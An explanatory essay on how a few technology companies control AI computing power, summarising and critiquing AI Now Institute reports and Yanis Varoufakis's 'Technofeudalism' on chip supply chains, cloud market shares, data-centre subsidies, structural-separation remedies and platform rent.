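# AI Now and Yanis Varoufakis on Big Tech's control of computing power

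## What compute is, and AI Now's 2023 account of who controls it

A few companies own most of the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI). The AI Now Institute and Yanis Varoufakis argue that this ownership already gives those companies economic and political dominance, even without artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people at most intellectual work. AI Now, a think tank that studies the social effects of AI and the consolidation of power in the technology industry, bases its argument on market structure and public policy in *Computational Power and AI* (2023), by Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West, and in *Artificial Power* (2025). Myers West, who co-directs AI Now, says the push to put AI everywhere is giving technology companies "new kinds of power that go way beyond just deepening their pockets". Varoufakis, an economist and former finance minister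 of Greece, bases his argument in *Technofeudalism* (2023) on a theory of "cloud capital", his name for networked machines and algorithms that shape behaviour and let their owners charge for access.

### Compute, market power and rent

"Compute" can mean the number of calculations a task takes, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or it can mean chips. Often it means a whole stack: specialised chips, the software that makes them usable, tools for managing data, and the data centres whose cabling, servers and cooling let thousands of chips work together. The wide meaning matters here because a company with a strong position at any layer can charge everyone who builds on top of it.

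A model needs compute for training and inference. In training, the developer runs vast amounts of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. In inference, the finished model generates a response to a user. Vipra and Myers West estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, probably cost more than $100 million, including the trial and error before the final run. A single response costs very little, but hundreds of millions of them can cost more than the training did, so a developer that rents its compute keeps paying for as long as it has users.

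A firm has market power when it can set prices or terms without losing most of its customers to rivals. Vertical integration means one company owns or controls several stages of a supply chain, as Google does when it designs AI chips, installs them in its own data centres and trains its own models on them. Lock-in occurs when a customer stays with a supplier because switching would cost too much.

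Profit in the everyday sense is the revenue left after costs, and in a competitive market a high profit attracts imitators who bring it down. Economic rent is income from controlling access to something scarce, beyond what it takes to keep that thing in use. If someone owns the only bridge over a river and charges far more than the bridge costs to build and maintain, the excess is rent, and it lasts until somebody builds a second bridge. A company's accounts don't separate rent from other profit, which is why much of the argument is about what keeps rivals out.

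### The supply chain, stage by stage

Compute reaches a model developer through a chain of suppliers. At several links Vipra and Myers West found only one supplier, or very few.

The first is ASML, a Dutch company that in 2023 was the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. These machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Vipra and Myers West attribute the choke points along the whole supply chain to high production costs and specialised knowledge. They also note that Dutch export rules required ASML to get permission before it repaired certain machines in China, so even equipment already in Chinese plants could end up idle.

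It is even harder to build more of the plants that use such machines. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took roughly 70 to 80% of the revenue from the most advanced chips in 2023, with Samsung and Intel about a year behind. The fixed cost of a fabrication plant was around $7 billion in 2017, by one estimate, and over $20 billion by the time of the report. Fabrication costs were growing by 11% a year and design costs by 24%, while the market grew by 7%, so fewer firms could afford each new generation. TSMC made the high-end chips of competitors Nvidia and AMD, and could decide whose orders came first. Even Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which were all designing their own chips or planning to, would face this bottleneck.

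Nvidia designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to TSMC. Its graphics processing units (GPUs) were first made for computer graphics. They carry out many small calculations at once, and training a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, consists largely of such calculations. In 2023 Vipra and Myers West judged the next-best designers to be at least a year behind, but a year's lead in hardware can disappear. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is a more lasting barrier to competitors. Programmers use it to run general computations on the chips, and over the years they have built up a lot of code and expertise around it. A firm that builds on CUDA ties its whole codebase to Nvidia, as Koh (2026) explains in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, and switching is a hassle even when another maker's chip is cheaper or faster. AMD's alternative, ROCm, covered far less in 2023. Vipra and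 Myers West expected switching costs to stay at least moderately high even once comparable software existed.

Estimates of Nvidia's share in 2026 range from about 60% to 90%, depending partly on what is measured. Koh gives around 80% of the market for high-end data-centre chips. The Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社), in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), gives about 90% of AI accelerators, while Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives about 60% of AI computing power. Google's own chips, called TPUs, probably explain much of the difference. They add a great deal to the world's computing power, but they hardly counted as sales because Google kept them for its own data centres until recently. Nvidia also seems to dominate among researchers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which tracks the chips that AI research cites, projects that Nvidia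 will account for about 91% of this year's citations.

Cailian Press puts Nvidia's margin at 75%, some 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. Part of that may be a reward for better engineering and part may be rent from the shortage and from CUDA, but it is impossible to tell from the margin alone how much comes from each. Nvidia's high prices have drawn in challengers. Google and Amazon now sell their own chips to other companies, and according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*, smaller rivals were winning over customers even before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026. Google and Amazon are also among Nvidia's best customers. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, attributes $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in quarterly data-centre sales to hyperscalers,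 the companies that run very large data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Most developers deal with the chain only at its last stage, the cloud, where they rent chips by the hour or on long contracts. The table compares the market shares that Vipra and Myers West cited with the Synergy Research Group figures that Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3*.

| Share of cloud infrastructure market | January–March 2023 | July–September 2026 |
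|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 32% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 23% | 19% |
| Google | 10% | 16% |
| The three together | 65% | 61% |

The four-point fall is weak evidence of a real decline. TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends* shows the three companies' combined share rising from 61% in late 2023 to 63% in late 2025, which is hard to reconcile with 65% in early 2023 and suggests that analysts have changed how they count. Amazon's decline and Google's rise are clearer. New sellers have also appeared, including SpaceX with 3% and CoreWeave and Anthropic with 2% each. The market grew by 55% in a year to $168 billion a quarter.

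These shares cover every sort of cloud service, from web hosting to payroll databases. For AI chips alone, the trend is the opposite. The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns them by converting every type into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's total, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63% in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. The estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that ownership of the hardware AI Now worries about has become more concentrated since the 2023 report.

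The cost of building at scale keeps newcomers small. By one estimate that Vipra and Myers West cite, the world had between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, of which only 325 to 1,400 could house an AI supercomputer. Cloud companies also sign up promising AI laboratories early, sometimes before the laboratories have a product, by offering deep discounts on compute and often an investment. Nvidia has reason to dislike this arrangement, since its largest customers may become its competitors, and in 2023 it steered scarce H100s toward smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave. The owners of compute therefore compete with one another where stages of the supply chain meet, and this competition drives much of the industry's vertical integration.

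### From scarce compute to dependent developers

Vipra and Myers West connect this chain to the kind of AI that companies build. Larger models perform better, so anyone who wants to compete at the top must build one larger than the current best. Larger models need more compute, which is scarce, so developers without data centres must get it from companies that have them, on those companies' terms. Data centre owners have spent enormous sums on hardware, so they gain if AI stays large and have reason to keep it that way.

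In 2023 there was strong evidence that AI used compute on a large scale and that compute was scarce. Large-scale models used about 100 times as much compute as other models of their day, and the amount they used had doubled roughly every ten months since 2015. Microsoft was reportedly rationing AI hardware among its own teams. The shortage has continued since the report. In August 2026, Cailian Press described hyperscalers expanding their data centres faster than chip supply could grow.

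AI developers also depend on the companies that own compute. Vipra and Myers West write that OpenAI accepted Microsoft's investment, and DeepMind its sale to Google, primarily because of the cost of compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still own very little of the compute they use. "There really isn't a path out of it," Myers West of AI Now has said of developers who want to work at scale. Owners have more options, because they can put their chips to other work. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, and Google and Meta run search features and advertising systems on theirs. Developers can only switch to another owner, but that option has some value. OpenAI now draws on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon.

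The last step is the weakest because it rests more on incentives than on observed conduct. Vipra and Myers West show that cloud companies profit from large models, but not that anybody favoured large models in order to fill data centres. A company that rations chips among its own staff has little need to create demand. The incentive would be stronger if supply caught up with demand.

They do have a mechanism that requires no scheming. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Researchers long ignored neural networks because no available hardware could run them well. That changed with powerful parallel chips, huge datasets from the web and money from the large technology companies. Hooker expects that as chips become more specialised, it will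 get harder to pursue ideas outside the mainstream. If she is right, a more frugal kind of AI would have to prove itself on machines designed for less frugal AI.

### Why the authors doubted the ways out

Companies could reduce their dependence on compute by building smaller models, but Vipra and Myers West saw few signs in 2023 that they were seriously trying. They give a technical reason why companies favor large models. As training runs grow, the demand for calculation rises faster than the demand for memory. Advanced chips run short of memory first, so a large model uses the chip more fully.

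Imitation looked more promising for a while. Stanford researchers further trained a small version of Meta's model LLaMA on ChatGPT's outputs, and the result, Alpaca, seemed to come close to ChatGPT. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested such imitators in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and found that they had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Training them on more of ChatGPT's outputs did not narrow the gap in ability, but starting from a larger base model did.

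Decentralised training would spread the work over many machines that don't need a single owner. In its best-known form, federated learning, each device trains on its own data and sends only encrypted results to a central server. The data differ from device to device, the devices need a lot of memory, combining the results securely is difficult, and the communication adds overhead. Vipra and Myers West consider these obstacles serious. They also say that if quantum computers or other new kinds of machine arrive, the firms already dominant in compute will probably have paid for them.

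Better algorithms had the best record of reducing the need for compute. OpenAI estimated that matching a 2012 model in 2020 took 44 times less compute than the original had, while hardware progress at its usual pace would have given an 11-fold gain. But the largest companies also compete fiercely on efficiency, and if everyone makes the same saving, the company with the most chips is still ahead. The claim that developers cannot avoid depending on the owners of compute rests on these judgements, all of which were about the techniques of 2023.

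### Remedies

Most of the report's proposals target vertical integration, and the strongest is structural separation, a rule that bars one company from operating at two stages of a supply chain. Vipra and Myers West would consider it in three places. Separating cloud services from chip design would keep cloud companies from locking customers into their own hardware. Separating CUDA from Nvidia's chips, or at least requiring some interoperability between hardware and software from different makers, would let developers change chips without rewriting their code. Separating the cloud from model development would end a conflict of interest, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent compute to developers whose models compete with theirs. Some start-ups had chosen Oracle because it did not compete with them. Separating the cloud from model development would also make clear which company is responsible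 for a model's safety.

The proposal to take chip design away from cloud companies is harder to defend now than when it was made. Google's TPUs are now the largest group of AI chips that Nvidia did not design, and Epoch AI estimates that their capacity equals almost four million H100s. A rule that forced Google out of chips would loosen lock-in at the cloud stage, but it would also remove Nvidia's most serious competitor in chips unless it let the business survive as an independent company. Vipra and Myers West treat the separations as parts of one programme, and this one makes much more sense if regulators have already opened up CUDA.

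Non-discrimination duties are a milder measure. They would leave the companies whole but oblige those at key points in the stack to serve all customers on equal terms, as the law has long required of "common carriers" such as railways. Merger control can stop a company from acquiring such a position in the first place. The model is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose chip technology Nvidia's rivals also use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opposed the purchase, partly because it feared Nvidia would restrict rivals' access, and the deal collapsed in 2022.

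AI Now's report on compute also discusses data minimisation, a rule that companies may collect only the data they strictly need. AI Now argues that data and compute partly substitute for each other, so a company that cannot outspend its competitors on compute will try to win on data. As the free data on the internet runs out, private data will matter more, and the big cloud companies hold a great deal of it in e-mail, documents and video. Without limits on reusing customers' data to train models, these companies would add an advantage in data to the one they already have in compute.

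### Subsidies and public compute

By 2023, governments had mostly chosen to spend money instead. Vipra and Myers West feared that badly designed spending would strengthen the dominant companies. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $52.7 billion for domestic semiconductors, along with a 25% tax credit. Very few firms can use such money to make advanced chips, and one of the largest projects to follow the Act was TSMC's $40 billion investment in Arizona. The plant changes where some chips are made but not which company makes them, and in 2023 the plan was still to send the finished chips to Taiwan for packaging.

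The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) raised the same worry about the cloud. A 2020 law directed the National Science Foundation to work out how the US could share computing power and data with researchers who cannot afford their own. Researchers did need the help, since the largest academic model of recent years had used only 1% as much compute as the largest industrial one. The final plan of January 2023 called for at least 18 providers, so that no single one could capture the resource. But compute was so scarce that Vipra and Myers West thought the NAIRR would probably still need a contract with one of the large cloud companies. Public money would then go to the incumbents, and a generation of researchers would learn to work on their systems. Requiring the resource to run across several clouds would have reduced the second effect, but the bill then before Congress did not do so.

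AI Now's own survey includes an exception. France paid for a public supercomputer, Jean Zay, which its national research centre operates, and an international group of researchers used it to train a large language model called BLOOM. A state can evidently own the machines instead of renting them, but keeping up with the big companies is harder. Governments were then committing hundreds of millions of dollars to compute for researchers and start-ups, while Amazon had announced $35 billion for data centres in Virginia alone.

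## AI Now's 2025 case that control of compute brings economic and political power

In 2023 Vipra and Myers West described who owned compute. AI Now's *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) examines what the owners gain from it. It argues that the big cloud companies profit whether compute is scarce or cheap, and that they use their political influence to protect themselves in case demand for AI falls short of expectations.

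### Gaining from scarcity and from plenty

While compute is scarce, its owners can charge a high price for it or ask for a stake in a promising AI laboratory instead. If models become more efficient, each answer costs less to produce and the owners can sell many more answers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google therefore have a reason to promote AI whatever happens to its price.

Cheap compute would also make owning the software through which people use AI more important. Microsoft can put its assistant, Copilot, into office programs that businesses already use, and Google can put its Gemini model into search. The consultancy Deloitte has a partnership with Google Cloud, so it can build Gemini into its government contracts more easily than a rival's model. A newcomer with a better model may have no comparable way to reach customers. Brennan and colleagues think this is why OpenAI wanted to buy Google's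 browser, Chrome, when the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell it.

AI Now's main example is OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft. OpenAI got cloud computing at a fraction of the usual price, and in return it promised to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and give Microsoft a share of its future revenue. By mid-2025 OpenAI could buy compute elsewhere, but Microsoft still had access to OpenAI's technology and a right to 20% of its revenue. A share of revenue is safer for Microsoft than a share of profit, because OpenAI owes it even in a year when it loses money. On $10 billion of sales, Microsoft would get $2 billion.

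Some of the money that OpenAI pays Microsoft came from Microsoft's own investment in OpenAI. AI Now calls such deals circular spending, and they weaken the example a little. Microsoft is in effect buying its own cloud services with that money, and it profits only if OpenAI brings in enough from paying customers or other investors.

Brennan and colleagues also thought Microsoft could block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. The conversion went ahead in October 2025 on terms the two companies had negotiated. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. This gave OpenAI, which wanted to rely less on Microsoft, more freedom to use other suppliers, but OpenAI also had to promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

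### Whether a new cloud company can escape

CoreWeave's example suggests that adding new cloud companies would not be enough to end developers' dependence. The company specialises in renting out AI chips and has Nvidia as an investor. When it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2025, its financial documents showed heavy debt and an almost complete reliance on big technology companies. Microsoft and others were sending it work that their own data centres had no room for.

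CoreWeave's cloud revenue has since grown to roughly $3 billion a quarter, so developers have another sizable seller to bargain with. But CoreWeave still needs Nvidia's chips, and its largest customers could stop renting from it once they have built enough capacity of their own.

Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) describe something similar in Europe in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, an analysis published in partnership with AI Now. Nvidia has backed new cloud companies there, such as Nebius in the Netherlands and Nscale in Britain, by giving them early access to chips and promising to buy capacity. Many of these companies have ended up supplying American technology firms because they could not find enough other customers to pay for such expensive hardware.

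### DeepSeek and the Jevons paradox

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek launched R1, a model that matched the best American ones at a fraction of the compute cost. If anyone could do this, owning data centres would matter much less. Nvidia's share price fell by nearly 17% in a day.

Brennan and colleagues doubted that much had changed. DeepSeek's savings were in the final training run. R1 also reasons at length before it answers, which takes a lot of compute at inference. Many people believed DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on the outputs of an OpenAI model, in which case the cheap model depended partly on an expensive one. On the day Nvidia fell, the shares of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors apparently thought cheaper models would help companies with products to put them in, though one day's trading shows only what investors expected.

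The more general reply is the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's total coal consumption, because steam power became cheaper and people found more uses for it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted that AI use would likewise "skyrocket". Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres at the time, so he had a strong interest in this being true.

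The paradox does not always hold. If the compute needed for one answer halves and people ask for three times as many answers, total use rises by half. If they ask for only 50% more, it falls by a quarter. Total use rises only when demand grows by a larger factor than efficiency, which economists describe as a price elasticity of demand greater than one. Whether demand for AI is that elastic, and for how long, is an empirical question.

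### What would count against the theory

The theory that incumbents win whether compute is scarce or cheap could be proved wrong. If compute became cheap and demand failed to keep up, cloud owners would be left with idle chips, falling revenue and large write-offs. The claim about software would fail if OpenAI or Anthropic built a large, profitable business selling directly to customers. Brennan and colleagues thought it unlikely that OpenAI could turn ChatGPT's users into such a business. The claim about dependence would fail if developers came to own most of the compute they use, or could get it without giving up equity or a share of their revenue.

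It also matters what "winning" means. A company can increase its sales while losing market share, or keep its share of a market in which nobody earns a decent return. Unless AI Now picks one measure in advance, almost any result will fit its argument. The cloud market grew rapidly in the year to September 2026, as one would expect from the Jevons argument. But chips were still short then, so nobody has yet seen how the incumbents would do in a glut.

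The big technology companies have bet on demand. Brennan and colleagues put the companies' spending on data centres at more than $180 billion in 2024, and reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend another $300 billion in 2025. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Introducing “The Data Centers Are Coming”* gives a projection of $700 billion for the same four companies in 2026. That figure covers all capital spending, of which AI data centres are a large part, so spending on data centres is probably growing somewhat more slowly than these figures. Very few rivals could spend even a tenth of the $700 billion. But the more the companies spend, the more they could lose if they have overestimated demand.

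### How the public comes to share the risk

Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the companies could be wrong. If demand for AI collapsed, the owners could switch many data centres to ordinary cloud work and let some leases lapse, but halls built for hot, densely packed AI chips are harder to reuse. The companies also have the political power to shift some of the risk to taxpayers and electricity customers, because state and local governments compete for their investment.

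In 2019, for example, before the boom in generative AI, Indiana exempted data centres from sales tax on equipment and electricity for up to 50 years. Indiana Michigan Power, a utility, estimated that a 1,000-megawatt data centre would pay $492.6 million a year for electricity. At the 7% sales tax rate that ordinary residents pay on their electricity, the exemption would save such a data centre about $34.5 million a year, or just over $1.7 billion over 50 years. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle could eventually use twice as much power.

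The sum is right, but it counts a dollar in fifty years as equal to a dollar today. At a discount rate of 5%, the exemption is worth about $630 million. The sum also assumes that the data centre would have come to Indiana without the exemption, since otherwise there would be no bill to tax. The evidence on this is mixed. Meta's $10 billion project in Louisiana was reportedly a "non-starter" unless the state exempted its servers from sales tax. But the Microsoft executive responsible for choosing sites told the *New York Times* that no case came to mind in which tax incentives had decided the choice.

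At least 32 states offered similar subsidies by 2025. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) cites a finding by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, that Texas lost over $1 billion to data centres in 2025 and Virginia over $700 million in 2024. The few states that have calculated their returns lose between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar they give up in sales tax exemptions. If those calculations are sound, the exemptions are a bad bargain even for a state that needs them to attract investment.

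An electric utility builds power plants and lines, then recovers the cost from its customers at rates that a state regulator approves. To attract a data centre, it may offer a discounted contract and then charge other customers more. Regulators often approve these contracts without opposition, and many of the details stay confidential. The contracts last about two years on average, while utilities need decades to recover the cost of a power plant. If a data centre closes or never opens, the remaining customers may have to pay for plants built to supply it.

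The mechanism is plausible, but the best-known figures do not show it. Brennan and colleagues write that six rate increases in less than two years raised Georgia customers' bills by 37%, and they blame demand from data centres. This is probably wrong for much of the rise, because in the same period Georgia Power was charging customers for expensive fuel and for two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant, which it finished years late and billions of dollars over budget.

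In Virginia, the utility Dominion Energy proposed a fuel charge that could add up to $10 a month to an average household's bill. Fuel charges depend on gas prices as well as demand, so the proposal does not show that data centres caused the increase. The state legislature's audit commission concluded in December 2024 that data centres were then paying their share of costs, but that their growth would probably raise everybody's bills. AI Now's warning about future costs is therefore better supported than its account of past ones. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (Omaar and Pasricha, 2026) argues more broadly that people often misidentify the causes of their worries about data centres.

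Companies also lobby against laws that would limit these advantages. In January 2025 a bipartisan group of Virginia lawmakers proposed bills on transparency, oversight and the fair division of electricity costs. A political action committee connected to the industry's Data Center Coalition gave state lawmakers more than $100,000. Only one of the bills passed. It would have allowed, but not required, assessments of the effects on water and farmland, and the governor vetoed it as "unnecessary red tape". This does not prove that the donations decided the votes, and the industry does not always get its way. In 2025 Oregon passed a law that put data centres in a separate class of electricity customer, despite technology companies' objections.

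### AI as a national priority

Subsidies are easier to defend if AI is vital to the nation. Companies have long argued that regulation would help China win a race for AI, and they used this argument against a federal data protection law and a 2022 package of antitrust reforms. More recently, the race has also become a reason to help the industry directly. The US Department of Energy has identified 16 federal sites for rapid data centre construction, and the government has backed a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft. In Virginia, opponents of a bill that would have required basic disclosures about data centres cited national security.

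Brennan and colleagues compare this policy to a bailout, in which a government uses public money to rescue a failing company or industry, except that here the help comes before anything has failed. The seven largest technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500 share index in 2025, so a collapse in AI would hurt millions of people with no other connection to the industry. That gives a government reason to step in, and investors who expect it to will take bigger risks.

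A government that treats chips as strategic does the industry favours, but it also has a reason to interfere and may restrict who can buy the chips. American export controls closed off a large market to Nvidia and Oracle, and both companies complained loudly.

### Why AI Now distrusts talk of artificial general intelligence

In AI Now's view, the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI) helps to sustain all this. If a system that can solve nearly any problem is a few years away, almost any sacrifice now seems justified. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has defended the energy use of data centres by arguing that people will not solve climate change by themselves but AI might. The promise also keeps investors funding more compute, which benefits whoever owns it. Brennan and colleagues argue that warnings that AGI could destroy humanity have the same effect, because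 they make AI seem all-powerful and encourage the US to race to build AGI before China does.

In their deal, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's board could invoke a clause on AGI to deny Microsoft access to OpenAI's most advanced technology.

None of this shows whether AGI is coming, since a company can profit from a prediction that turns out to be true. Brennan and colleagues offer some evidence for doubt, a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the survey is a poor guide to current opinion, let alone to whether AGI is coming. The argument about power does not depend on the survey. The promise of AGI attracts money to the owners of compute today even if AGI is far off, and, as Brennan and colleagues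 recognise, their control of compute matters even more if it is near.

### Inflated power and a house that always wins

*Artificial Power* partly acknowledges a tension in its argument. It calls the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption" and says that AI is a bubble with no profitable uses in sight. It also says that the big companies can gamble on AI because "the house always wins". AI Now has kept both ideas. In *The Data Center Storm*, slides for a March 2026 workshop, Finn (2026) listed the "hyper consolidation" of Big Tech's power and, right after it, a "precarious" AI market.

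The two claims are easier to reconcile if they are about different companies. In early 2025 the developers were the fragile ones. OpenAI had lost $5 billion and was valued at $300 billion. Part of the money a developer loses goes to its cloud supplier as revenue, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have other businesses to support them if a developer fails. This explanation holds for a moderate disappointment but less well for a collapse, in which the supplier would lose its customer, its investment and the use of its new data centres all at once. The consultancy Bain & Company estimates that the build-out needs $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to be profitable, more than the combined 2024 revenue of Amazon, Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

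Economics alone does not guarantee that the incumbents will always win. They need customers or, failing that, a government willing to cover their losses. AI Now's thesis would be stronger if it said that the incumbents will probably lose less than everyone else, and that how much less depends on politics. That would also explain why AI Now thinks organising is worthwhile, since organising would make little sense if the outcome were already fixed.

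### The roadmap, data centres and Europe

The roadmap in *Artificial Power* relies less on regulators than the 2023 proposals did. Brennan and colleagues want campaigns about things people already notice, such as electricity bills, wages and prices set by algorithm, and they give unions a central role. Nurses at the health company Kaiser Permanente stopped the rollout of a system that underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. The roadmap also includes a "zero-trust" approach to regulation, in which companies must prove that their systems work and do no harm, and independent bodies test them.

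On competition, the roadmap repeats the call for structural separation and extends it to partnerships formed since 2023. It would bar hyperscalers from investing in or partnering with competing AI developers, a remedy the Department of Justice proposed in its search case against Google and later revised. It would also bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. Cloud companies could not use what they learn from hosting a customer to build a competing product, and developers would have to make their models work on any cloud.

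Brennan and colleagues are sceptical of public compute, partly because of the National AI Research Resource pilot. The pilot began in January 2024 with donated resources, including cloud credits from Amazon, $24 million in computing from Nvidia and $1 million in credits from OpenAI. It helped more than 300 researchers and others but did little to reduce anyone's dependence on the donors. Brennan and colleagues would rather public money went to research that doesn't assume bigger models are better.

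Since then AI Now has concentrated on data centres. A county can refuse them building permits, though it has no say over who designs chips. In the toolkit, AI Now offers local officials model rules on zoning, water, noise and tax, and asks Congress for a temporary national moratorium on new data centres and a promise not to bail out AI firms. By December 2025, grassroots opposition had led to the rejection or withdrawal of at least 13 projects in Indiana. One reason for a national rule is that developers can move. When Elon Musk's company xAI met resistance to a project in Memphis, it moved the project just across the state line into Mississippi.

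Public opinion has become favourable to this strategy. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. The legal scholar Huq's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026) describes the November 2026 elections as a national and bipartisan reaction against data centres. About a week after the vote, the *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) attacked the bill, then in Congress, as a "backdoor bailout" that would override state and local powers and speed up construction in exchange for token protections for electricity customers.

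A moratorium fits awkwardly with AI Now's economic argument. If the owners of compute profit from scarcity, a ban on new data centres makes the existing ones more valuable and keeps out newcomers such as CoreWeave. Structural separation would reduce that advantage, but a county can turn down a data centre much more easily than Congress can break up Amazon. If the moratorium succeeds without structural separation, it may slow the industry and leave the incumbents more dominant.

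European governments have mostly tried the opposite, building more compute and encouraging people to use AI. Kaltheuner and Saari argue that this can increase dependence on American clouds. Their example is DeepL, a German translation company that had made a selling point of processing customers' data on its own servers. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would start using Amazon's cloud as well. DeepL's multinational clients wanted fast service everywhere, no European provider could match Amazon's reach, and Amazon's marketplace gave DeepL an easy way to sell to businesses.

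European policy has also put training first, with plans for huge public "gigafactories", but everyday use of AI mostly requires inference. The most capable models are proprietary, and their developers offer them mainly through Amazon, Microsoft and Google. That leaves European clouds with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The largest of these need expensive chips that would sit idle until enough customers arrived, whereas a hyperscaler can use its spare chips for its own products. Kaltheuner and Saari warn that if Europe builds public capacity for inference anyway, the leading American laboratories may be the only customers large enough to fill it.

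## Varoufakis's case that cloud capital has replaced profit with rent

AI Now treats the big technology companies as capitalist firms with too much market power. In *Technofeudalism*, Varoufakis (2023) argues that their owners have moved beyond capitalism. He says platforms such as Amazon have replaced markets, and rent has replaced profit. Markets and profits still exist, as they did in the Middle Ages, but in his view they no longer determine who holds power. He finished the book soon after ChatGPT appeared and discusses AI only briefly, so it is not obvious how far his theory covers compute.

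### Machines that steer people

Varoufakis starts from Marx's idea that capital, such as a loom or a tractor, helps to make goods for sale and also gives its owner power over people who need it to earn a living. Cloud capital (chapter 3) is built to change behaviour. His main example is Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. As users teach Alexa their tastes, its suggestions improve and they come to trust it, which lets Amazon steer them towards particular products. Television advertising also created desires, but it sent everyone the same message and could not adjust to each viewer's response. When an Alexa user buys something, Amazon takes a cut of the price, although it did not help make the product.

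Cloud capital also grows through unpaid work, which Varoufakis considers new. A factory owner pays workers to build more machines, but much of the value of YouTube or Google Maps comes from people who post videos, write reviews or carry phones that report traffic jams, mostly for nothing. Varoufakis calls these people "cloud serfs". The more they put into a platform, the more they lose by leaving it. He calls Amazon's warehouse workers "cloud proles", but thinks a nineteenth-century factory hand would recognise their situation.

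Varoufakis calls firms that sell through a platform "vassal capitalists". They still own workshops and employ people, but Amazon or Google can cut them off from most of their customers by removing a link. He argues that such a platform is not a market, because an algorithm decides which buyer meets which seller and buyers cannot talk to one another. In *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, an August 2026 essay carried by ZNetwork, he compares amazon.com to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, except that amazon.com serves its owner.

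Varoufakis's final step is to argue that platforms collect rent, which competition does not erode as it does ordinary profit (chapter 5). He calls the platforms' cut "cloud rent" and treats it as the same kind of income as the rent from a building in an improving neighbourhood, where the owner gains from other people's enterprise without doing anything.

His best-known figure for the importance of unpaid work is wrong. He writes that Big Tech's workers collect less than 1% of their firms' revenue, against about 80% of income at companies such as General Motors and ExxonMobil. According to their 2022 accounts, Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave employees about $19 billion in shares, nearly 7% of its revenue, and Meta gave $12 billion, about 10%, before salaries. At ExxonMobil, 80% of revenue would have been about $5 million per employee. He may have meant 80% of value added, which is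 revenue minus bought-in supplies, but then he is comparing a share of value added with a share of revenue. Even so, Facebook would be worth little without its users' posts.

### What a 30% commission pays for

Varoufakis's clearest example is the App Store. Apple invited outside developers to write iPhone apps with its free software, and it takes 30% of what they sell. He calls this a ground rent on all the developers' revenue, but Apple charges it only on apps and digital goods, not on taxi rides or shoes ordered through an app. Since 2021, developers who earn less than $1 million a year have been able to pay 15%.

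For the $3, Apple hosts the app, checks it for malware and handles the payment. An ordinary card processor would charge about 60 cents for that last service. In Appendix 1, Varoufakis defines rent as whatever a buyer pays beyond the minimum needed to produce the thing, so by his definition only part of the $3 is rent.

Courts have tried to work out how much of Apple's $3 commission on a $10 sale is rent. In 2021 an American judge in Epic Games's case against Apple accepted an estimate that the App Store's operating margin was above 75%, which would mean that less than 75 cents of the $3 covers costs and more than $2.25 is left over. In October 2025 Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal put a fair commission for distributing apps at 17.5%, which would make $1.75 the price of a service and $1.25 an overcharge. Apple rejected both findings. The rent is hard to estimate more exactly because the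 App Store shares costs, such as developing the operating system, with the rest of the iPhone business, and there is no neutral way to divide them.

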